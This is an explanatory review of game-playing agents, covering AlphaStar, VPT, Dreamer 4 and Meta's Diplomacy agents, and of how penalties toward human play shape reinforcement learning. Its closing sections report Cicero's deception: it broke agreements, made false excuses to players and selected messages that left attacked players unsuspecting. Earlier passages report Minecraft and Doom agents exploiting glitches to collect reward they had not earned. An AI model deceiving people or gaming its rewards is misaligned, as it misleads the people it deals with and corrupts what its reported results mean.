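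The final version used a camera and could make at most 22 actions in five seconds. Unlike a person, it could still select any set of units anywhere on the map, and it could aim more accurately at places outside the camera's view. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit these abilities, "because of the human prior". If so, the penalty kept the agent from winning in ways the designers would have considered unfair, without anyone having to specify them.

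The evidence for this is thin. The paper cites a statement by Wünsch, one of its own authors, that the agent's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. The statement does not mention the human prior, and the paper describes no comparison with an agent trained without it. Another of its results even suggests the opposite. When the researchers raised the limit on actions per minute, performance fell, possibly because the agent learned fine control of units at the expense of varied strategies. If that guess is right, the human prior did not stop the agent from using the extra speed.

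Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), who built a small copy of AlphaStar, argue by contrast in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* that so much human data makes the agent likely to imitate people instead of exploring new strategies. The professionals who watched AlphaStar did not find it imitative. Diego Schwimer said its strategies and style were "entirely its own".

The variety of AlphaStar's play is easier to check. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, counted the units in its games on the official server. In every Zerg-against-Zerg game, the agent built its army from the same four unit types: Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. The imitation policy had been able to build everything. The counts don't show whether these four are simply the best units in that match-up or RL had narrowed the agent's play despite the penalty, z and the league.

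### What the re-implementations confirmed and changed

TStarBot-X, Tencent's re-implementation of AlphaStar, played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. It learned from 309,571 replays and processed training data at about one-thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. Han and colleagues first copied AlphaStar's league as closely as they could. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few kinds of units.

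To restore variety, they trained six extra imitation policies, each on replays that featured a particular unit or tactic, and used them as starting points for specialized exploiters. They also wrote rules for situations that the agent was slow to learn through RL, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft, and penalized the main agent for deviating from them.

The KL penalty slowed the main agent's progress because it pulled the agent toward a weak imitation policy. That policy struggled against players in the Platinum tier, one below the Diamond level that AlphaStar's imitation policy had reached. Han and colleagues added another penalty, applied in the first four minutes of each game, for straying from a copy of the agent saved about 12 hours earlier. This reference improved as the agent did. Progress sped up markedly, both in the 57-day run and in week-long comparisons.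 The final agents won 24 games out of 24 against two Master-level players and 11 out of 12 against two Grandmasters.

The first version of the paper also reports that the main agent moved away from human build orders as RL went on, despite the penalty and the z reward, and that giving it a different z made little difference to its play. When Han and colleagues applied the z reward all the time, the build orders stopped drifting but the agent improved much more slowly, so they chose the stronger agent over the more human one.

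Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) had more success with the original method in *SCC*. Their agent, StarCraft Commander, used imitation, a KL penalty toward the imitation policy and a z reward, with no handwritten rules. It played Terran and had about 30 years of game experience per agent, compared with AlphaStar's 200. In June 2020 it beat each of two professional champions by two games to none.

Imitation needed little data. A policy trained on 4,638 replays reached a peak win rate of just over 70 percent against the "Elite" bot, about the same as one trained on all 105,034 under the same settings. The quality of the replays mattered more than the number. Training on about 17,000 games by players rated above 5,300 gave a peak of around 85 percent, roughly 10 percentage points higher than training on a similar number by players rated above 4,300.

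Both teams had to change how exploiters start. An exploiter that returns to the imitation policy has to catch up with a main agent that keeps improving, and with less computing power this takes too long. In TStarBot-X, many exploiters continued from earlier exploiters that were still competitive. In SCC, new exploiters could start from the current main agent and earn a reward for following a chosen z. SCC's exploiters had great difficulty finding and executing attacks such as the reaper rush, an early attack common among human players, when winning was their only reward. They learned to do so when they were also rewarded for following a z, and the main agent learned to defend.

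The two projects support the overall recipe, but neither paper reports a run without human data or without the KL penalty, so they do not test the gains that Vinyals and colleagues measured for each part. SCC offers some evidence on whether a human prior restrains an agent. Its average rate rose from about 250 actions per minute to about 400 during RL, even though the penalty applied throughout. Wang and colleagues consider 400 comparable to top human players, so the agent stayed within the human range. Its strategies moved further from human play. In one of the professional matches, it won with a mass of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground. People seldom used them that way, and some players have since adopted the strategy.

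## Minecraft agents: internet video first, then reward

AlphaStar learned from replays of players trying to win, then trained for the same goal. A language model's pretraining text is far more mixed, and the reward that follows often concerns only a small part of it. The game agent closest to this pattern is the one in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022). It first learned from about 70,000 hours of internet video of people playing Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials, build and explore. It then trained with RL on one task, making a diamond pickaxe.

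In this case, the idea of broad pretraining came to games from language models. OpenAI built VPT and presents it as a way to do for games and computer use what GPT had done for language. Unlike text, video does not show the actions to imitate, in this case the player's keystrokes and mouse movements. OpenAI therefore trained a second network on about 2,000 hours of contractors' play with recorded keystrokes. This network inferred each missing action from the frames before and after it.

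The pretrained policy controls the game with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does, and acts 20 times a second. It can chop down trees, swim and hunt, but it is poor at longer tasks. It makes 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned it on videos of people starting a new world, selected by keywords such as "let's play episode 1". The resulting *early-game policy* made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but showed no new skills. This stage corresponds roughly to the supervised fine-tuning of a language model.

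### A reward for every item on the way

To make a diamond pickaxe, a player has to collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, smelt iron for an iron one, and then dig deep for diamonds. This usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, but the agent had only 10 minutes per episode. If only the diamond pickaxe had earned a reward, the agent would almost never have received any reward, so Baker and colleagues rewarded every item along the way, up to the quantity they thought a person would gather.

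The agent can earn up to 1 point for each of eight kinds of wooden and stone items. One crafting table is worth the full point, while each of the first eight logs is worth an eighth of a point. The limit is 2 points each for coal and torches, and 4 each for iron ore, iron ingots and the iron pickaxe. Every diamond is worth 8/3 points and every diamond pickaxe 8, with no limit.

Even this reward can encourage the wrong behavior. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to get more reward is to dig straight down for stone, but this leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also describes an agent that used a glitch to collect the reward for a crafting table it had not made. The agent that started from the early-game policy did not use the glitch.

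### A penalty in place of random exploration

In Minecraft, the random exploration that an entropy bonus encourages achieves almost nothing. To get one log, a player already facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. A policy that pressed the button with probability one half at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

Baker and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward the pretrained policy, which steers exploration toward what people would do. The penalty matters most during the long stretches between rewards, since even human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe.

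As in AlphaStar, the penalty also preserves skills that have not yet led to reward. The pretraining videos include people smelting iron, so the policy may have some ability to do it. But at first the agent never gets far enough to try, and without the penalty, thousands of updates from chopping wood could erase the ability before it leads to any reward.

In the notation used earlier, the penalty is

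β·KL(π₀‖π)

where π₀ is the frozen pretrained policy. The paper's wording mentions the trained policy first, but its formula puts the pretrained policy first, which by the usual convention makes this a forward KL. Baker and colleagues cite AlphaStar for the penalty, and AlphaStar probably used the same direction, which suits the aim of keeping skills.

The researchers started the weight β at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each training iteration, so it halved about every 1,400 iterations and ended near 0.027 after roughly 4,000. A low weight failed to protect the agent's skills, but a high one kept it from pursuing the reward. Gradually lowering the weight protected the skills early, when most of them had not yet earned a reward, and later gave the agent more freedom to depart from human play.

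### How far the four agents got

Each full run took about six days and gave the agent roughly 200,000 hours of play, nearly three times the length of the pretraining video. Baker and colleagues compared four agents.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Average reward | Items obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No (entropy bonus) | Close to 0 | Occasional sticks from broken leaves; never logs reliably |
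| Pretrained policy | Yes | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces; no iron ingots |
| Early-game policy | Yes | About 25 | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Early-game policy | No | At most about 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |

The paper gives exact success rates only for the three hardest items. Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57 percent of episodes, found diamonds in 15 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 12 percent. The best agent did better than people on the first two but much worse on the last. People who found a diamond usually went on to make the pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, while the agent did so only about one time in eight.

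RL added a great deal to imitation. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, later tested an early-game VPT policy trained without RL and found that it never made even a wooden pickaxe in 1,000 hour-long episodes.

The second and third agents show how much the starting policy matters. The fine-tuning videos were already part of the pretraining data, yet the extra round of imitation nearly doubled the reward reached with RL. Baker and colleagues think the original policy was so unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the materials, that the agent could not learn through RL that smelting leads to reward.

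A more skilled starting policy did not give a better final result. Contractors had also recorded themselves building simple houses, and a policy fine-tuned on those recordings could make stone tools before reward training began. In preliminary runs with somewhat different settings, this policy improved faster at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after 800,000 episodes and was more likely to smelt iron. The house-building recordings may have covered too little of what the longer task requires.

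### Does the penalty prevent forgetting?

Without the penalty, the fourth agent stalled after about 100,000 episodes. It learned to collect only four items reliably, all of which the early-game policy could already make before RL. Baker and colleagues conclude that the agent probably forgot the later skills while practicing the early ones.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of forgetting. Only the agent with random weights had an entropy bonus, so removing the KL penalty also removed the only term that explicitly encouraged the fourth agent to explore. The researchers also had to lower that agent's learning rate to about one-seventh of the usual value, because at the usual rate it did not learn to collect logs. They suspect that the penalty also prevents overly large updates early in training. Each result comes from a single training run, though the gap between 4 and 25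 points is probably too large to be due to chance.

Other experiments show forgetting more directly. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) reports that RL made an imitation-trained agent better at the early steps of a task but significantly worse at the later ones. The agent spent most of its time on the early steps, so most updates came from them and overwrote what it had learned from people about the later steps. To counter this, the researchers added a KL term that penalized divergence from the agent's own past policies.

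*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) found similar losses of ability in other tasks. Even when an agent relearned a lost ability, its final policy differed considerably from the pretrained one, which suggests it had found a new solution instead of recovering the old one. Agents trained with methods for retaining skills also explored more rooms. Exploration and skill retention are hard to separate, because an agent that has forgotten how to reach a place cannot explore what lies beyond it.

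### Dreamer 4: practice inside a learned simulator

Dreamer 3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds without any human data, so VPT's failure when trained from random weights does not show that an agent needs human examples to find them. But Dreamer 3 had an easier interface. Hafner and colleagues note that it received its inventory as an input and had special commands for crafting, whereas VPT had to drag items around a menu with the mouse.

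Its successor, Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, uses the mouse and keyboard and learns entirely from recorded human play. Training has three stages:

1. A *world model* learns to predict what the game will show next after each action. The data are 2,541 hours of contractors' play recorded for VPT.
2. The network also learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. This produces a cloned policy and a reward model.
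3. RL improves the policy as it practices inside the world model.

The agent plays the real game only for testing. During the third stage, a penalty of 0.3·KL(π‖π₀) keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the cloned policy. The penalty has a fixed weight and uses reverse KL, the opposite direction from VPT's. Hafner and colleagues chose this direction so that the policy would stay within "the space of reasonable behaviors".

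The penalty also helps here because the game and the reward are both predictions that could be wrong, and a policy that stays close to human play mostly meets situations that the simulator learned from. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned simulation of the shooting game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, which would not have worked in the real game.

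In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, the cloned policy and the final agent reached these items:

| Item | Cloned policy (% of episodes) | After RL (% of episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The gains are larger for later items partly because improvements at successive steps multiply. Among episodes that reached iron ore, the share that went on to make an ingot rose from about 44 to 59 percent. Among those with an ingot, the share that went on to make an iron pickaxe rose from about 61 to 73 percent. The agent also reached the iron pickaxe faster, in an average of 13.3 minutes instead of 17.0.

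Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7 percent of episodes, compared with almost 20 percent for VPT in much shorter episodes. But VPT had trained extensively in the real game. Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT's imitation policy, but they count all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found. The policy trained on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28. Hafner and colleagues report no run without the KL penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

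### From one task to many

VPT's reward covered one goal. *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) instead used about 100,000 automatically generated Minecraft tasks. Each task shows the agent an outlined object from another viewpoint, and the agent must find the object and approach, break, use or hunt it.

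Average success rose from 7 percent after imitation to 28 percent after RL. In archery, it rose from less than 1 percent to 28 percent, so RL could build on a skill that almost never worked after imitation alone. RL without the imitation stage failed.

Training this agent also used a reverse KL penalty toward its imitation policy. Without the penalty, performance became unstable and collapsed late in training, whereas VPT's agent without a penalty stalled early. With the penalty, the agent could still predict where the target was and whether it was visible almost as well as before, even though RL no longer trained those abilities.

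Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 uses a language model as the starting policy. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes training a Gemini model to imitate people in several 3D games and then applying RL with verifiable rewards. During imitation, the developers mixed in Gemini's original pretraining data, which they found crucial for keeping its ability to reason and converse. SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as SIMA 1, but SIMA 1 was not built on Gemini, so the improvement does not measure what RL added. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that agents based on a later Gemini model have since finished Minecraft.

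Other developers have extended only the imitation stage. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used behavior cloning to train one policy on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On games it had not seen, its success rate was up to 52 percent higher in relative terms than that of models trained from scratch.

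## Diplomacy agents from piKL to Cicero

A player in the board game Diplomacy depends on help from others, who have to guess what that player will do. An agent that makes moves no person would think of can win at Go or StarCraft II, but it may not win at Diplomacy. Researchers at Meta therefore penalized their agents for departing from human play, to keep them compatible with human partners. This work led in 2022 to Cicero, which negotiated with people in English. Cicero's developers trained its language model only to imitate, and applied reward to the plans behind the messages.

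### Seven players who need one another

The game begins in 1901 on a map of Europe. Each of seven players runs a power such as France or Turkey and starts with three or four units, each an army or a fleet. Of the map's 75 regions, 34 are *supply centers*, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Every turn, all players submit orders for their units at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring region, or support another unit's hold or move, and a fleet can carry an army across water. The side with more support takes a contested region, and equal support usually leaves everyone in place. A player acting alone therefore makes little progress, but units can also support another player's units.

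In the full game, players negotiate in private messages before each turn, and no promise is binding. *No-press* Diplomacy has no messages, so players can signal their intentions only through their orders. Most games end without an outright winner. The Meta researchers usually scored these games by squaring each player's number of centers and dividing by the sum of all the squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers would score 66, 23 and 11 percent. The scores in a game add up to 100 percent, so an equal share among the seven players is about 14 percent.

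In two-player zero-sum games, self-play with a suitable method and enough computing power is guaranteed to arrive at a policy that does not lose on average in a balanced game, whoever the opponent is. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate. There may be countless conventions for cooperating, and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not come up with English.

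The same thing can happen without any messages. Suppose France and Germany can take a region together if one attacks and the other supports. It makes no difference which of them attacks, so self-play may settle on either arrangement. An agent that has learned the arrangement in which France attacks may later play France alongside a person who expects Germany to attack. Both then attack without support and fail. More self-play would not help, because the agent's copies always follow the same arrangement it does.

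### DORA: superhuman against one opponent, average among six

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, tested how well an agent could learn the game through self-play, without human data. Their agent, DORA, has one network that proposes orders for every player and another that estimates each player's final score. On each turn, DORA looks one turn ahead and calculates an approximate *equilibrium* among the proposed orders. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own. DORA plays its part of the equilibrium and trains both networks on the results of this search, much as AlphaZero does with its own.

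The number of possible actions makes exploration hard. A unit has 26 valid orders on average and a player may have up to 17 units, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders to choose from. DORA starts with orders that already work well and randomly changes those for units near one spot on the map. If a variation does better against the equilibrium, DORA adds it to the orders under consideration.

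This was enough for a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the same map and the same kinds of orders. DORA played 26 games against top players of that version, who could practice against it first, and scored 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. A program trained only to exploit a frozen copy of DORA won about 90 percent of its games against that copy. Still, DORA's success against top players rules out the size of the action space as the main obstacle.

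The seven-player results were very different. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another, so two equally good and compatible agents would each score about 14 percent. SearchBot, an earlier Meta agent, looks ahead using networks trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA | 7.5% |
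| A second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

The two DORAs differed only in the random numbers used in training. Neither could have been much stronger than the other, yet each did badly when playing among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play can lead to incompatible equilibria.

DORA later played in a no-press tournament against six people in each game. Over 50 games its average score was 13 percent, with a standard error of 3 points, while the people in those games averaged 14.5 percent. DORA had beaten the best players of the two-player version, but it was about average among these players, who ranged from beginners to experts.

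Three expert players reviewed some of these games without knowing which agent was playing. One noticed that DORA, playing Turkey, kept playing as if Russia would not attack, and wrote that it did not seem to account for "vindictiveness", people's tendency to strike back even when this is not their best move. In another game, DORA played France and attacked Italy, its only ally.

### How piKL combines search with imitation

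An agent that imitates people avoids these misunderstandings but plays weakly. Jacob and colleagues looked for something in between with a search method called piKL. As described earlier, each player i in their method has a utility made up of its game reward and a penalty for leaving the human-trained anchor policy τ:

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ·KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the other six players. If those were fixed, the formula for a single choice would give the best policy at once. But the value of an order depends on what the others do, and they are choosing at the same time. piKL therefore works in rounds:

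1. A policy network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player. The same network serves as the anchor policy.
2. Every player draws a set of orders from its current policy. A value network, also trained on human games, estimates what each of the player's alternatives would have earned against the others' draws. Q(a) is the average of these estimates for action a over all rounds so far.
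3. Each player's policy shifts toward actions for which both Q and τ are high, and the process returns to step 2.
4. After the last round, the agent plays from the average of its policies over all rounds.

The rule in step 3 comes from asking which policy would have earned the most penalized utility so far. The method adds a bonus for randomness, so that early policies do not overreact to a few draws. Divided by the number of rounds, the quantity to maximize is

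Σ π(a)·[ Q(a) + λ·log τ(a) ] − (λ + κ)·Σ π(a)·log π(a)

where κ is the weight of the bonus after the division and shrinks as the rounds go on. This has the same form as the objective for a single choice, and the same algebra gives the update rule:

π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + λ·log τ(a)) / (λ + κ) )

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its sum over all actions. When κ is negligible, the rule reduces to τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the earlier solution with λ in place of β. At λ = 0 the human policy has no effect, and the rule becomes *hedge*, a standard method for finding equilibria. When λ is very large, the result is pure imitation. If the anchor policy gives all actions equal probability, piKL leads to what economists call a quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better actions more often but not always.

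Like β earlier, λ determines how much a difference in value changes the odds. Suppose one set of orders is worth 2 percentage points more than another. At λ = 0.1, that difference multiplies its odds by only 1.2, so the choice mostly follows human habit. At λ = 0.001, it multiplies them by almost 500 million, and habit matters only when two options are nearly equal in value. Such near-ties are probably common in Diplomacy, because many support orders have no effect unless another unit's order matches them. Knowing the local convention also helps most in these cases.

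### A limit on the distance from human play

Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL stays within a certain distance of the anchor policy. The proof uses *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Let R be the total regret after T rounds. One fixed policy the player could have used is τ itself, which pays no penalty. On average, then, piKL's penalized utility can fall short of τ's by at most R/T:

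(average reward of τ) − (average reward of π) + λ·(average KL from τ) ≤ R/T

If all rewards lie between 0 and D, then π can have earned at most D more than τ. Averaging several policies cannot raise their average KL divergence from τ, so the final policy π̄ satisfies

KL(π̄‖τ) ≤ (D + R/T) / λ

With a suitable setting, R/T shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on, which leaves a limit of D/λ.

For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, far too loose to guarantee human-like play. The inequality before it is more informative because it uses the actual gain over τ instead of the largest possible one, so a small gain allows only a small departure from human play. If the search improves expected score by 2 percentage points on some turn, the divergence at λ = 0.1 is at most 0.2 nats once regret is negligible.

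### Strength and prediction together

Jacob and colleagues tested how well piKL predicted human orders in 226 games left out of the networks' training. They also had it play 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did, and its score was 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001, it did better than search without a penalty by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in prediction. The paper also reports gains from human-guided search in chess and Go.

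DORA predicted only 29.1 percent of human orders. HumanDNVI-NPU, a related agent that started from human-trained networks and continued with self-play, predicted 37.8 percent.

The penalty probably raises piKL's score because the search has to predict six other players. Without the penalty, the search treats all of them as if they will play the equilibrium it calculated, so its moves may depend on support that the other players don't give. In AlphaStar, the penalty helped exploration during training, but that can't explain the gain in piKL, which does no training and keeps its networks fixed.

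However, piKL was only slightly stronger than unpenalized search. In games with players drawn at random from a pool of eight agents, piKL at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9 percent and the best unpenalized search 31.3 percent, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The imitation policy averaged 7.9 percent. Most of the gain in strength therefore came from search, while the penalty mainly kept the stronger player predictable.

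### Diplodocus: self-play with a range of λ

piKL improved the choice of orders but still relied on a value network trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues next used piKL inside self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, trains much as DORA does, except that piKL with a fixed human anchor policy replaces the unpenalized equilibrium calculation. The value network then learns how positions turn out when everyone plays well but in a human way. Values based on pure imitation are less reliable in positions that require accurate defense, because the imitation policy makes too many blunders.

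The researchers also replaced the single λ with a range. In each round of the search, every player draws a λ at random, so the agent allows for both people who mostly follow habit and people who calculate closely. During play, λ can be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with the lowest value, 0.0001.

The agent uses a lower λ for itself than for other players. A high λ helps it predict people, who have habits, but would make the agent follow a habit in its own orders even after finding something better. The other players also don't know that they are facing an agent that calculates well, so they will respond as they would to an ordinary player, and the agent can plan for that response. On the first turn, it uses higher values for everyone, including itself, so that its openings are more varied and more like those of people.

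Another agent, BRBot, took this idea to an extreme by training, with no penalty of its own, against players who followed the imitation policy exactly. BRBot can therefore learn to rely on blunders that the imitation policy makes but real people rarely make. In games among a mixed population of agents, BRBot averaged 18 percent, while two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28 and 29 percent. This test may have favored Diplodocus, because five of the eight agents in the population also used piKL with a range of λ.

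### The tournament with people

The tournament in which DORA scored 13 percent also included BRBot and both versions of Diplodocus. The versions differed in the λ values used during self-play, which were 0.0001 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 and 0.1 for Diplodocus-High. The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The organizers paid people by the hour instead of by result to discourage collusion.

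| Participant | Rank by Elo | Average score (± one standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, agents included, who played at least five games. Both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA, a difference too large to attribute to luck. The differences among the top scores are well within the margins of error, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. BRBot scored 23 percent, which suggests that an agent with even a crude model of human play can achieve most of Diplodocus's score.

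All three experts named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which one. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak", each after seeing a different set of seven games.

### Starting from human play was not enough

The paper also tests whether the penalty was necessary, or whether starting self-play from human-trained networks would have been enough. An agent called DNVI started that way and then trained without a penalty. During training, the researchers tracked the score against six human-like search agents and the accuracy in predicting human orders in about 630 games set aside for testing.

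Like DORA, DNVI moved away from human play as training continued. Diplodocus-High improved its score considerably while its accuracy stayed high, and it ended far ahead of both agents in score and accuracy. In the mixed population, DNVI averaged 15 percent, only slightly more than DORA's 13. A DNVI variant that kept using the original human policy to propose orders during self-play reached 20 percent.

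Starting from human play without the penalty had not been enough for AlphaStar either, but its main risk was losing useful skills. DNVI may well have become better at playing with copies of itself, but its new conventions made it a worse partner for anyone else.

### Cicero: reward for the plan, imitation for the words

Full Diplomacy adds conversation, which increases the risk that an agent will drift from human conventions. Earlier negotiation programs had developed unintelligible language under self-play. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues avoided this in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* by separating Cicero's dialogue from its planning.

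Cicero's dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, pretrained on text from the internet. Meta trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online Diplomacy games to predict the next message from the conversation so far, the position on the board and an *intent*. An intent is a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. For example, if the intent is to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might generate a message asking whether that player could help with the move.

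People do not attach intents to their messages, so the researchers trained another model to infer them by predicting players' orders from their conversations. The orders players submitted were not always reliable labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. The researchers therefore removed the 5 percent of turns in which a player seemed most likely to have lied, based on the estimated likelihood that someone would send a message such as "you lied to me last turn" afterward. On a small test set, the inferred intents matched the content of the messages 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simpler method.

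During a game, Cicero's planner supplies the intents. It uses piKL with a range of λ, but its anchor policy also depends on the conversation, so a message can change what Cicero expects people to do. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85 percent confidence that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet. If England answers with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack, sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast to defend. Cicero gives a promise less weight in its predictions if the person who made it would gain by breaking it, and has no separate lie detector.

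Once it has predicted the other players, Cicero chooses the orders a that maximize

u(a) + 0.003·log τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected score and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose those orders after the same conversation. It then selects what to propose to each partner. Among orders that the partner seems reasonably likely to accept, it picks the ones that are best for Cicero.

The value and policy networks behind these calculations were trained through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. In the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that no agent sent messages during this training because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. But the anchor policy predicted the orders of all seven players together, so it retained traces of the coordination that private messages had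 produced in human games.

In training Cicero, Meta never used reward to make sentences that led to better results more likely. This is the main difference from RLHF, where the reward changes the probability of each word. Cicero could become better at choosing what to propose, but it learned how to word its proposals entirely by imitation.

### Filters and a limited role for value

The imitation model made many mistakes, including proposing impossible moves, contradicting itself and miscounting units. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real messages from corrupted ones, rejected 53 percent of the candidate messages in Cicero's games with people. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's intended orders seem less likely. On a small test set, it caught 65 percent of the messages that contradicted the intent.

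One further filter scored messages by their expected results, but it ran only during play and did not change the language model. Cicero drafted eight messages and estimated how the recipient would respond to each. If the best and worst differed enough in expected score, it discarded the worst three and chose at random from the rest. The developers set the threshold so that this would happen about 15 percent of the time. They wanted to prevent blunders without restricting the dialogue too much, so they did not have Cicero automatically send the highest-scoring message.

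### Forty games with people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

The players did not know that one of their opponents was a program. The site told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Meta informed participants about Cicero only after the experiment. Brown and colleagues explain that people in earlier tests had tried to find the agent to attack it. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed Cicero. The short turns may have helped it go undetected, because people under time pressure also make careless mistakes.

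Two expert players, both co-authors of the paper, rated messages written for 126 game situations without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They judged 93 percent of the messages written with intents consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 83 percent of those written without. The share they considered notably good rose from 29 percent without intents to 37 percent with them.

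In simulated games against six imitation agents, Cicero's average score was 32.0 percent. It fell to 25.8 percent when the researchers replaced the RL-trained networks with a value network trained only on human games. RL therefore helped, though less than planning as a whole.

These simulations could not measure the quality of the dialogue, because scores against imitation agents depended almost entirely on how many messages an agent sent. In human games, players who often send friendly messages also tend to act friendly. The imitation agents had learned this correlation, so anyone who wrote to them often enough could take advantage of them. Removing the intents or the filters did not lower Cicero's score, since it could then send more messages and the imitation agents had not been trained to notice that the messages were worse.

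### The dispute over deception

Lying is common in Diplomacy, but Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero's planning had made its dialogue "largely honest and helpful". Their argument is that Cicero bases its messages on its intents, which are the orders it plans to submit that turn. They chose this design to make Cicero as honest as possible.

Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues rejected this description in *AI deception*, a survey published in 2024. They argued that Cicero had broken agreements, told falsehoods and planned deception. In one example, Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to attack England. It promised England protection in the North Sea and then told Germany that the attack could go ahead. In another, after a technical failure had kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

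Meta responded that Cicero was purely a research project, that its models could only play Diplomacy, and that the company had no plans to use the work in products. The response answered concerns about wider harm but did not explain the examples.

The two sides were partly using different standards. Meta asked whether a message matched Cicero's plan when Cicero wrote it. Park and colleagues counted as deception any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, even without an intention to lie.

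Cicero can mislead people even when the intents work. It recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a promise that matches the plan when Cicero makes it may not match a minute later. Cicero then has very little incentive to keep the promise. In the formula for choosing its orders, an option that is 100 times less likely given the conversation loses only about 1.4 percentage points of expected score. Its planning also does not account for how a betrayal might affect its relationship with a player later in the game. Its intents for future turns come from a model that imitates people, who often break their word in this game.

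The value filter favors messages likely to prompt a response that suits Cicero's actual plan. If Cicero plans to attack, it usually benefits most when the victim stays undefended. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the filter as a way to avoid revealing compromising information, which is ordinary discretion in Diplomacy. But under the critics' definition, repeatedly selecting messages that leave a victim unsuspecting could also count as deception.

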